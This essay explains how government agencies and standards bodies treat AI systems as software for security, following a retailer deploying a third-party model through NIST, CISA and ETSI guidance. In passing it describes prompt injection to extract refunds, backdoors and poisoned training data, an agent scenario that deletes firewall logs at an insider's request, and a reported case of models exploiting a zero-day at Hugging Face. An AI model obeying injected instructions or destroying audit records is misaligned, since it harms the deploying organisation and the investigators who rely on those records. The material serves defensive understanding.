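# Treating AI Systems as Software for Security, and the Risks of Deploying Third-Party Models

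## What an AI system consists of and what it means to deploy someone else's

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software, data, interfaces and infrastructure needed to use it. Government security agencies class these systems as software and ask organisations to build, test, deploy and maintain them using existing software practices. Some specialists agree but think those practices need additions for AI. Others argue that engineers cannot secure a language model, which takes in text and produces text, the way they secure other programs. The disagreement matters in practice because most organisations that use AI deploy a third-party model, one that somebody else built, and take on whatever weaknesses it has.

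Much of the guidance comes from public bodies, and the terminology in US guidance has recently changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 (reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives the new term the same legal meaning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the federal government, accordingly renamed its main project in this area *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* but left its earlier documents unchanged. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

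### The parts of the system and who makes them

A furniture retailer that wants a language model to answer its customers' emails might choose an open-weight model, one whose builder has published the weights so that anyone can download, change and run them, and install it on its own servers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, lists training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services among the components of such a system, and the retailer makes very little of this itself.

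The builder trained the model on data, which for a language model means an enormous collection of text from websites, books and program code. Some of it comes through other organisations that compile datasets. The retailer chose none of this data and probably cannot find out what it was. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that researchers at F5 Labs, a security company, looked at Chinese open-weight models and noted that their builders mostly do not disclose the training data.

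Training turns the text into weights. NIST defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. The builder starts with more or less random numbers and has the model predict the next fragment of a text. The builder then adjusts every number slightly to make the correct fragment more likely, and repeats this an immense number of times. The result is billions of numbers that no person wrote. An engineer at the retailer could open the file and read every number without learning how the model will reply to a complaint about a broken chair.

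Several companies may have helped produce those numbers. One does the pre-training, the long first stage on general text. The same company or another does the post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Someone else may then fine-tune it, training it a little further on narrower material such as customer correspondence. For this reason, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in its guidelines on what the inventory of an AI system should contain, recommends that the entry for a model's producer allow more than one name.

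The weights are distributed in a file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes, and they usually come with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model works on. The builder normally packages all this, although anyone can repackage it, and the retailer downloads it from a repository such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for thousands of publishers. Some file formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, so just loading the file can run code.

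Before a model can run, a program must read its file of numbers into memory and assemble the model from them. That program uses libraries, which are packages of ready-made code such as PyTorch, and those libraries use others. Technology companies, universities and volunteers write them. The retailer's engineer types one installation command and receives dozens of packages, mostly by authors she has never heard of. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that the number of libraries and tools in a typical AI system makes it harder to be sure that every component is secure. Even widely used ones can have serious flaws.

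The serving program runs on top of the libraries. It accepts each request, runs it through the model and returns the text. The retailer would probably use an existing one, such as vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. The program depends on an operating system, graphics processors, and the drivers and firmware that make those processors work, all from other suppliers. An attacker who controls the server also controls the model on it, even though none of these components is unique to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* makes the general point that an AI system's security is closely tied to the security of its infrastructure.

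The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It begins with standing instructions, the first part of the system the retailer writes itself, which tell the model to answer politely, quote the returns policy and pass legal threats to a person. The serving program joins these instructions to the customer's email and feeds both to the model as one stretch of text. Strangers therefore write part of the model's input, and one of them may try prompt injection, which means placing text in an email so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

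The remaining parts are the connected tools, which the system needs to look up orders, send replies and perhaps issue refunds. The retailer's staff write the code that connects the model to these functions, while the order database, payment service and mail service usually come from vendors. The choice of tools largely determines how much damage a bad output can do. Without tools, the worst result is a draft that an employee throws away, but if the model can trigger refunds, a bad output can lose the retailer money before anyone has read it.

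### Three ways of using a third-party model

Instead of downloading the model, the retailer could have paid a provider to run it and sent each email over the internet, or it could have used one of the many altered copies of a well-known model that other people have put online. In all three cases the retailer is the deploying organisation, meaning it puts the model into its own operations and is the first to face the consequences. A supplier here is anyone who builds, modifies or distributes a model or component that others deploy. The retailer's choice among these options determines what it can examine and change.

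| Way of using the model | What the deploying organisation can inspect | What it can change | Who decides when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Inputs, outputs and whatever documentation the provider offers | Prompts, tools and the settings the provider exposes | The provider |
| Downloaded original | The files and every weight, but rarely the training data | Everything, including the weights | The deploying organisation |
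| Copy modified by others | The files and every weight; the changes only as far as the modifier recorded them | Everything, including the weights | The deploying organisation |

In a hosted service, the provider keeps the model on its own machines. Providers of closed-weight models, whose weights stay private, often add guardrails and security monitoring, according to Help Net Security. But the customers' emails leave the retailer's premises, and the model may change. A new version can alter the tone or layout of the answers, and the business then has to repeat its tests, according to the Entrepreneur piece. Some providers also host open-weight models. The retailer could download and study the published weights, but would normally have to trust the provider that the service runs the same ones.

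A downloaded original stays the same until the retailer changes it. The Entrepreneur contributor, who argues for open weights, considers this their great advantage because a company can test a model against hundreds of its own cases and then rely on it not to change. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models. Nvidia, which replied that the risks are not unique to open systems, sells the processors that open models run on. The two sides largely agree that a developer cannot change a model once someone has downloaded it. This protects the retailer from changes it did not ask for,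 but it also means the retailer gets no improvements until its staff install a new version.

The larger difference is who supplies the safeguards around the model. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced a joint paper on this by Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Help Net Security, the two companies warn that an organisation running an open-weight model on its own infrastructure may have to provide safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle. For the retailer, this could mean filtering incoming emails, checking replies before they go out, restricting who can reach the model and watching for odd behaviour. In the companies' view, the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and they do not conclude that open weights are inherently riskier.

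Copies modified by others are common and mostly have innocent purposes. People fine-tune a model to improve it at one task, merge two models by combining their weights, or compress a model by storing each weight with less precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that each of these operations can weaken a model's built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. The retailer would naturally test a model by feeding in a few hundred old emails and grading the answers, but this measures task performance and could miss the weakened protections. Someone with malicious intent could also add a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

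A buyer may not realize that a model is a modified copy of another. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a research paper from the network company Cisco, uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an example. Public documentation shows that some of them descend from weights by the Chinese company Alibaba, others from weights by Meta, and others from NVIDIA's own, but all are labeled with NVIDIA as the publisher. NVIDIA did not hide the ancestry, but a buyer with a rule about which suppliers it accepts would have to check the documentation as well as the label to apply that rule.

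Official guidance sometimes divides the field differently. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify and do not write text), NIST (2026) separates models run on the organisation's own premises from models hosted by a third party. It considers both arrangements for a tool that screens job applicants' résumés, one of the outline's two scenarios. Where a model runs determines who can inspect it, but does not show who last altered its weights. If the retailer ran an original model and a stranger's modified copy on its own servers, both would count as on-premises models.

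### The security terms, with examples from ordinary software

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's confidentiality (by reading what they should not), integrity (by altering what they should not) or availability (by stopping the system from working). Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, broke confidentiality. An attacker could send a server a very short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the claimed length, so the server returned the message plus up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

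A system's supply chain is the data, models, libraries, hardware and services it depends on that come from elsewhere. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added their own code to its official updates. About 18,000 customers installed the tampered version while following security advice to install updates promptly from the real maker.

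Secure by design is the principle that makers should build in security from the start rather than leave it to the customer. Makers of cheap cameras and routers long ignored it by shipping every unit with the same factory password and trusting buyers to choose a new one. Most buyers never did, and in 2016 malware named Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices by trying about sixty common username and password combinations. A maker who follows the principle gives each device its own password or prevents the device from working until the owner sets one.

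A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public number assigned to a known vulnerability so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 refers to a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could run code on a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Administrators used the number to search their systems for the flaw, which newspapers named Log4Shell.

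Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes, but the flaw in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years, gained the maintainer's trust, and then added a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it in March 2024 only because he wondered why his logins took half a second too long. AI systems can also have both accidental and deliberate flaws in parts that ordinary software doesn't have, such as training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists poor or biased training data, a weakness that involves no attacker, separately from data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data to change what the model learns. The resulting models might misbehave in similar ways, but someone who plants a flaw will usually try to hide it from the tests they expect, which a careless builder has no reason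 to do.

Flaws differ in who knows about them as well as in how they got there. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before its discoverers reported it, and during that time it had no CVE identifier and no scanner checked for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before its maker has had any time to fix it. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day during an unplanned break-in at Hugging Face, the sort of repository from which the retailer got its model. An accidental flaw may be unknown to everyone. It can then still cause a malfunction, but no attacker can deliberately exploit it. At least one person always knows about a planted flaw and has no intention of reporting it to the public list.

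## The view that AI systems are software and standard security practice applies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps US government bodies and companies defend their networks, stated this view in an August 2023 post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. In it, CISA officials Lai and Spring thought that people surrounded AI with too much mysticism. They wrote that AI is "a type of software system", so its makers should do what CISA asks of any software maker, which is to treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life, and to deliver a product that is secure without extra cost or much configuration. They list ten activities, including design, testing, deployment and incident management, in which AI engineers should apply the practices the software community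 already expects. They accept that some practices will need additions for AI, particularly in data management, but want engineers to start with what exists.

Herpig (2020), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, recommended a security approach "rooted in conventional information security". CISA (2023) made this idea an official position in its AI roadmap of November 2023, which has since been archived. There it compared AI with earlier generations of software whose makers had left security to the customer, much as the makers of the cameras that Mirai took over had done.

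The US National Security Agency (NSA) took the same position the following April in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries. The guide is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, as the furniture retailer would with a downloaded model. The agencies write that "AI systems are software systems" and that "Models are software", which, like any other software, may have vulnerabilities or malicious code.

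Calling a model software is a bolder claim than calling a whole AI system software. Few people would deny that a system containing a serving program, libraries and an operating system is software, but a model on its own is mostly a file of numbers. If it counts as software too, the retailer should inspect it, track its version and be wary of its origin, as it would with any outside program. The agencies leave room for a difference between models and other software, since they write that a model may have malicious "properties" as well as malicious code.

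### The reasons behind the view

Most of an AI system consists of ordinary code on ordinary computers. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google estimated that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data into and out of the learning part. The figures are a rough illustration, and they describe Google's prediction systems, not language models. But the retailer's system is similar. Apart from the weights, nearly all of it is the kind of software that security teams have looked after for decades.

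Attackers also have decades of experience with such programs. Lai and Spring point out that attackers have well-established methods for breaking into an AI system whose conventional parts contain publicly known flaws. AI has so far made these methods faster without replacing them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate parts of an attack, and it found that attackers using these tools target the same vulnerabilities as before. These attackers were using AI and not necessarily attacking it, so the alert doesn't measure how often conventional methods succeed against AI systems. It does suggest that a server with an old, unpatched flaw will be attacked sooner than it would have been in the past.

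An attacker who controls the computer has little need to fool the model. Someone who wants the retailer's system to approve refunds it should refuse could search for wording that misleads the model, and search again whenever that wording stops working. If she breaks into the server instead, she can rewrite the standing instructions, replace the weights, or bypass the model and call the refund function directly. Lai and Spring similarly argue that an attacker can change an image recognition model's outputs by compromising the system it runs on. This may even give the attacker more power, because someone who fools a model usually controls only the input she sends, whereas a flaw in the server's memory handling might let her alter everyone's input.

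Another reason to apply standard practice is that putting security off creates more work later. Lai and Spring write that AI engineers have taken on too much technical debt by avoiding established practices, and they call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in which a shortcut helps a team finish sooner but adds work each time somebody has to change or repair the result. The credit card comparison comes from *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, a 2014 workshop paper on maintenance by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues. They had noticed that a team can build a machine-learning system quickly and then face very large costs in keeping it running.

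CISA's officials applied the phrase to security, where it fits reasonably well. If the retailer's engineer doesn't record which libraries she installed, she saves an hour. But when someone announces a serious flaw in one of them, she has to search every server for that library while attackers are doing the same.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) only partly supports CISA's view. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus a set of their own, and that the usual ways of cleaning up code are not enough to fix the additional ones. One of these is entanglement, which they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When engineers change one input to a model, the importance of all its other inputs may shift, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. Ordinary practice would therefore fix the ordinary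 problems but leave some of the others unsolved.

The last reason is that companies already have security teams, budgets and people who answer for failures. The NSA and its partners advise that whoever is accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for that of its AI systems. If another department runs the AI system, it should work with the IT department to make sure the system meets the organisation's standards. This would matter at the retailer if customer service had installed the model without the security team's knowledge. The argument holds even if models turn out to be quite unlike other software, because somebody still has to patch the server and respond when something goes wrong. However, a team trained on servers and networks may not know how to examine a model.

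### What three of the practices mean for a model

Lai and Spring are most specific about the handling of model files, CVE identifiers and bills of materials.

Proponents of this view want programs that process model files to resist attempts to run untrusted code, and they want engineers to write these programs in memory-safe languages. Memory-safe languages address a separate danger. A model file typically states how many numbers it contains. A carelessly written program in C or C++ may set aside space for that amount and then copy in whatever the file actually holds. If the file holds more than it states, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who has chosen the surplus carefully may get the computer to run it as code. A memory-safe language such as Rust or Java checks the limits and stops the copying. In *Summoning Demons*, Suciu gives an example from OpenCV, an image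 analysis library, in which memory corruption could lead to code execution (CVE-2016-1516).

Memory safety does not protect against file formats that can hold instructions, because the loading program can run those instructions without a memory error. Using a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, or having the loader reject anything else addresses this problem. Both measures protect the computer from the file, but neither affects what the model does once it runs. The retailer could safely load a file that contains a model with a backdoor.

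CVE identifiers already work for the libraries and serving programs around a model, as the OpenCV example shows. Lai and Spring want the AI engineering community to adopt such identifiers generally. Before he wrote the CISA post, Spring had studied the difficulties with Galyardt and other colleagues in a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers (*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2021). An identifier for a flaw in one particular model would have a clear benefit, because the retailer could check its records to see whether it runs the affected version, as administrators did with Log4j.

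Some flaws affect more than one model, though. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a vulnerability note about models trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time. The center warns that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to make arbitrary errors, and describes this as a vulnerability "in the algorithm". The warning applies to a very large share of modern AI. An identifier would give the problem a common name, but an administrator who looked it up would learn only that her model, like almost all others, is affected. CISA's roadmap nevertheless included plans to enter AI vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue, and to take one through the existing disclosure process as a test.

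A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions and sources. Lai and Spring argue that such a list should cover AI models and everything they depend on, including data. The retailer's list would include the serving program, PyTorch and the dozens of packages installed with it, the tokenizer, the exact version of the weights, and any customer letters used for fine-tuning. When a flaw in one of these becomes public, the engineer can check the list instead of searching the servers.

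Data is the hard part to list in a bill of materials for an AI system. Sculley and colleagues observed that compilers and similar tools can automatically work out which pieces of code depend on which others, but tools that do this for data were far less common. The retailer also can't list training data that the model's builder has never disclosed. In 2023, CISA was still planning to check whether existing formats and tools for bills of materials could cover AI software.

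### The objection that AI is unpredictable

Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, regard red teaming as one part of the testing and evaluation that engineers have applied to software for more than forty years. Red teaming here means that outsiders try to make an AI system fail or misbehave. Spring and Bawa were replying to the many people who doubt that ordinary testing can cope with a system that may give different answers to the same question. Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates their CISA post to 26 November.

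Spring and Bawa mainly argue that conventional software has always been unpredictable too. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order of operations and the program fails to enforce the right order. Such faults are intermittent and often hard to reproduce. Small changes can also have disproportionate effects in programs without AI. For example, a flaw in the web server NGINX, CVE-2021-23017, could give an attacker total control of the machine through a change to one or a few bytes of input. Spring and Bawa also point to Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no general method can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

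These examples show that AI is not the only unpredictable software, but they are weaker evidence that AI is unpredictable in the same way as other software. Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking how every program will behave, but engineers do prove useful things about particular programs. Once somebody had found the NGINX flaw, its developers could identify and correct the faulty code. An engineer who discovers that the retailer's model handles one type of complaint badly has no specific lines of code to correct.

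Spring and Bawa would probably call this a tactical difference. They accept that AI needs its own tools and benchmarks, but not that it needs a separate process with separate management, which would take time and money to achieve similar results. They are persuasive on that narrower point. A company can plan tests, record failures and decide whether a product is fit for release in much the same way for a model as for a braking system, even if the tests have little in common.

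### Whether AI-specific problems can wait

Lai and Spring's most contestable claim in the 2023 post is that AI-specific problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". This is often right as advice on what to do first. If criminals are already using a flaw in the retailer's server, fixing it is a better use of a month than making the model harder to mislead.

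The claim assumes that the same attacker could take either route, which is doubtful for a system that reads messages from strangers. A customer who wants an undeserved refund probably can't break into a server, but she can send an email, and a prompt injection requires nothing more. The model is her easiest way in, even if the server is neglected. The post instead gives examples of inputs that make cars misbehave or hide objects from security-camera software. Lai and Spring also give no figures on how often attackers choose one route over the other, so the ranking rests on their reasoning about what attackers would find convenient.

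It also assumes that one can judge the rest of the system separately from the model. Suppose that the retailer's refund service has no known flaws, accepts requests only from authorised programs and logs each payment. If an email misleads the model into requesting a refund, the service will pay because the request comes from an authorised program, even though every conventional part has worked correctly. A defender of CISA's view could answer that no secure system would let such an unreliable component issue unlimited refunds, and that restricting each program to the access it needs is itself standard practice. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. The retailer would have to know how easily a stranger can mislead the model before deciding what access to allow, so it would need to consider the AI-specific problem from the beginning.

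A third-party model may also have a backdoor that someone planted in its weights. The retailer would then install the backdoor along with the model, and securing the server would not stop it from running.

CISA's officials concede that AI-specific problems will remain after engineers have adopted all the standard practices. Their example is the adversarial input, which an attacker designs so that a model will misclassify it. Security specialists already classify the failure to check input properly as CWE-20 in a public list of common weaknesses. Lai and Spring consider adversarial inputs "conceptually similar" to this weakness but different in practice.

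Inputs to an AI model are harder to check than inputs to ordinary software. A web form that asks for an eight-digit order number can reject everything that isn't eight digits. But a photograph of a road sign with a few misleading marks on it is still a valid photograph, and a customer's email may contain any words, so the programmer has no simple rule for separating harmful inputs from harmless ones. If CERT/CC is right that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, better checking will reduce the problem but not remove it.

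Lai and Spring's other comparison, to intrusion detection systems, is stronger. These systems look for signs of an attack in network traffic, and attackers have long disguised their traffic to get past them. Defenders still use these systems but add other protections behind them. Security teams therefore have experience with components that an attacker can sometimes fool. However, companies may let an AI system issue refunds, which they don't normally let an intrusion detector do.

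Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model by studying or querying it. Lai and Spring therefore concede that even a risk-neutral organisation would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to the data behind it. This makes little difference for weights that are already public. But if the retailer fine-tuned its copy on customers' letters, it would have to guard the resulting file as carefully as the letters, which few companies would think of doing with an ordinary program.

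### The view in 2026

The agencies still held this view three years later, when AI systems had begun to act autonomously. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In agentic systems, a model plans a series of steps and carries them out with connected tools. Under the heading "AI security as part of cyber security", the agencies advise organisations to handle AI within their established security frameworks and not as "a separate or standalone discipline".

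Their justification differs slightly from the earlier ones. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because these run on software and hardware, operate over networks and interact with other digital services, which exposes them to many of the same threats as other IT systems. This is easier to defend than the claim that models are software, since it depends only on the model's surroundings, though it also proves less. A model that runs on an ordinary server inherits the server's weaknesses, but methods for securing the server won't necessarily secure the model.

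One of the agencies' scenarios describes a failure that standard security practice could have prevented. A company sets up an agent to install software updates and gives it permission to write almost anywhere on its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The model failed to recognise a suspicious request, which is a problem peculiar to AI. But the deletion was possible only because the agent had more access than its job required and accepted instructions from someone outside the privileged IT group, both of which security engineers would have recognised as mistakes in the 1990s.

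The same agencies acknowledge that standard security practice is not always enough. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agentic systems are harder to secure than traditional digital ones and carry risks beyond those of traditional software. They warn that the relevant standards are immature and that organisations should expect unexpected behaviour. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a broad restriction that would be unusual for well-understood software.

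Later guidance applied the view to "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which somebody sends complex queries or traps a model in a loop to run up its owner's bill. Such attacks hardly existed before AI services charged by the amount of text they process. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that CISA and four allied agencies suggest sending usage figures to security monitoring platforms, where a sudden rise might also point to stolen data. An organization's existing security team can then watch for these attacks with the tools it already uses.

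*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA in October 2026, bases its advice on existing cybersecurity frameworks but adds "novel considerations". The agencies say these arise mainly because advanced systems can act on their own and are skilled at hacking.

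## The view that standard practice needs additions for AI

Many specialists think an AI system needs the same security work as other software, plus some that no other software requires. Only months after Lai and Spring's post, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an official version of this view, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), with agencies from 16 other countries as partners. Lai and Spring had considered AI-specific weaknesses important mainly in systems that are otherwise secure. The agencies write that such weaknesses "need to be considered alongside standard cyber security threats", so a company should work on both at once.

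### Why the agencies consider AI different

The agencies begin their explanation by defining machine learning as software whose models recognise patterns in data without a person having to program the rules. The furniture retailer's refund service might contain a rule that nobody gets a refund after 30 days, and changing that rule means changing the code. The retailer's language model got its behaviour from training data, so an attacker can change that behaviour by corrupting the data. An attacker who can't reach the data can try prompt injection. The agencies list three possible results of such attacks: the model performs worse, users get it to do things they aren't authorised to do, or it reveals sensitive information about itself.

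They call the exploitation of such weaknesses adversarial machine learning, but they define the term broadly enough to include weaknesses in hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. Because it would cover a memory flaw in the library that loads a model as well as poisoned data, the label is a poor guide to which problems are new.

Most of the advice that follows is ordinary software advice with additions for AI. For example, the agencies want developers to track technical debt "as with any software system", but warn that AI teams probably have more of it because they work fast and have few settled protocols. They also want companies to scan imported models and run them in isolation, as they would with any untrusted code.

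The agencies also point out that a change to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, and they suggest treating major updates like new versions. For example, someone in the retailer's customer service department might add "be generous to loyal customers" to the model's standing instructions. Few companies would think of this as a software release, but it could affect thousands of refunds, and under the guidelines somebody should test it first. The agencies add that a simpler, more transparent model may be better than a large one that is hard to interpret. The retailer might need only a small model to sort emails into categories for its staff.

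### NIST's additions for developing a model

The 2023 guidelines closely follow NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025), few software development methods cover security in detail, so developers usually have to add it. The SSDF is a core set of practices that they can add to any method. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities.

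Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to AI models in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Their document, numbered SP 800-218A, is meant to be used together with the SSDF. They see a special difficulty in the "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data". In the retailer's order database, a customer's address is data, and a careful programmer never lets the computer run it as code. A model has no such boundary, because its training data shapes what it does and a customer's email can work as an instruction.

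Only six of the 48 tasks in SP 800-218A are new. They cover monitoring the development environment, protecting training data and weights, and checking data before use. The other 42 come from the SSDF, a few of them slightly reworded. Booth and colleagues add advice for AI to most of these older tasks, but they add nothing for ten of the 48, including the choice of secure default settings.

Three of the older tasks show what the additions look like:

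| Subject | What the SSDF asks for any software | What SP 800-218A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (task PW.4.4) | Verify that components from other parties meet the organisation's requirements | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired datasets before using them |
| Weights (task PS.1.1) | Store all code so that only authorised people, tools and services can reach it | Store weights in the same way, permit only indirect access to them and consider preventing all human access |
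| Model testing (task PW.8.2) | Design and run tests, and record the problems and proposed fixes | Test all models for vulnerabilities, and test again after retraining or adding a data source |

Suppose the retailer buys a set of sample complaints to fine-tune its model. Under the ordinary task, it would check the seller and scan the files for malware. With the addition, it would also ask where the complaints came from and whether anyone had altered them. One of the new tasks has developers look for signs of poisoning, such as two hundred letters that share an odd phrase and are all paired with a reply granting a refund. Booth and colleagues accept that it isn't always possible to establish where data came from, and ask developers to record which data has no known source. For a downloaded model, that would often include all of the original builder's training data.

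With indirect access to weights, for instance, engineers can send the model questions through a program but can't copy the file. Secrecy matters little for weights that are already public, but somebody could still tamper with the retailer's copy. Booth and colleagues want developers to monitor the confidentiality of weights only for closed models, but the integrity of weights for all models.

The testing addition differs most from what software teams normally do, which is to repeat their tests when the code changes. If the retailer fine-tunes its model again on last month's letters, the code stays the same, but the model may answer any email differently because of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

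SP 800-218A covers developing a model and building it into other software, but not deploying it or running it day to day. The retailer's engineers would therefore find advice on fine-tuning the model and connecting it to the order database, but little on running it afterwards.

NIST has been revising the SSDF itself. The draft of version 1.2 adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates. In the updates practice, NIST prefers that customers control any updates to the software they use. Neither practice is specific to AI, but the updates practice would suit a retailer whose hosted model changes without warning. NIST planned to finish the revision by the end of March 2026. In mid-April, its *Secure Software Development Framework* website still listed the draft as its latest news.

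### How an overlay adapts a catalogue of controls

NIST's additions for systems already in use are control overlays. A control is a single security requirement, such as giving each user no more access than the job requires, and SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of them. NIST also publishes baselines, which are selections from the catalogue for systems of low, moderate or high importance. Many controls have a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it will do something. An overlay adapts these controls and baselines to one technology or setting. NIST explains that people writing an overlay can select controls, modify them, fill in the blanks and add guidance on applying them.

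NIST's concept paper for the overlays begins with the claim that "AI systems introduce risks that are distinct from traditional software", according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). But on its project website, NIST says the controls manage risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". These statements are compatible if the old methods work against the new risks, which is more plausible for stolen weights than for poisoned ones.

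NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI includes worked entries for eleven controls. One is RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, which requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. NIST fills this in by specifying scans when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses from its own risk assessment. NIST also asks organisations to consider how to extend their existing scans to machine-learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries and model files, and refers them to its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

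A company that uses a model to screen résumés might scan its servers every month and retrain the model after each round of hiring. Under the overlay, it would also scan after each retraining. If the engineers had installed an outdated library during retraining, the scanner would probably find it. But conventional scanners look for known flaws, and nobody has a list of these to compare the new weights with. The outline offers no other way to examine the weights. NIST's third occasion for scanning also partly replaces one blank with another, since the organisation still chooses the interval.

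RA-05 is nevertheless the most specific of the eleven entries and is the only one in which NIST fills in a blank. The other ten add only discussion, and NIST does not change the requirement itself in any of the eleven. But the overlay adds to what organisations would normally have to do, because six of the controls are not in the moderate baseline that NIST assumes they have in place. One of the six requires developers to model threats to the system, and another requires the organisation to prevent outsiders from extracting information about the model.

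None of the overlays is finished, and only the one for predictive AI has any published text. NIST plans others for generative AI, for AI agents working alone or together, and for developers, along with a volume on method. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it was aiming to publish the first full drafts between April and June and, if resources allowed, the whole series in 2027. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the January outline was still the newest text on its website. The retailer's model writes emails, so the retailer would need the overlay for generative AI, which is still only planned.

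### The European standard and the Cyber AI Profile

Europe has a finished standard, which began as a technical specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (April 2025). It covers an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, it has 13 core principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track. The core principles include identifying and protecting assets and enabling people to take responsibility for the system. The end-of-life phase is a useful addition for the retailer because a fine-tuned model that nobody uses any more may still contain customers' letters. The 2023 guidelines stop at operation and maintenance and mention decommissioning only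 in passing.

In December 2025 ETSI issued an updated version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). ETSI says AI poses challenges that traditional software did not, citing data poisoning among other reasons. But it also defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, so it takes the middle position that standard practice needs additions for AI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the 2023 guidelines and a UK government code of practice, so the standard is not independent evidence that those guidelines were right.

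The standard applies to systems intended for deployment, including generative ones, and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as a shared baseline for vendors, integrators and operators. Standards bodies in Estonia and Slovenia had adopted it by early January 2026. The Estonian catalogue lists no related directive or regulation, so that listing does not tie the standard to a legal duty. A company may still choose to follow it, or a customer may require it in a contract.

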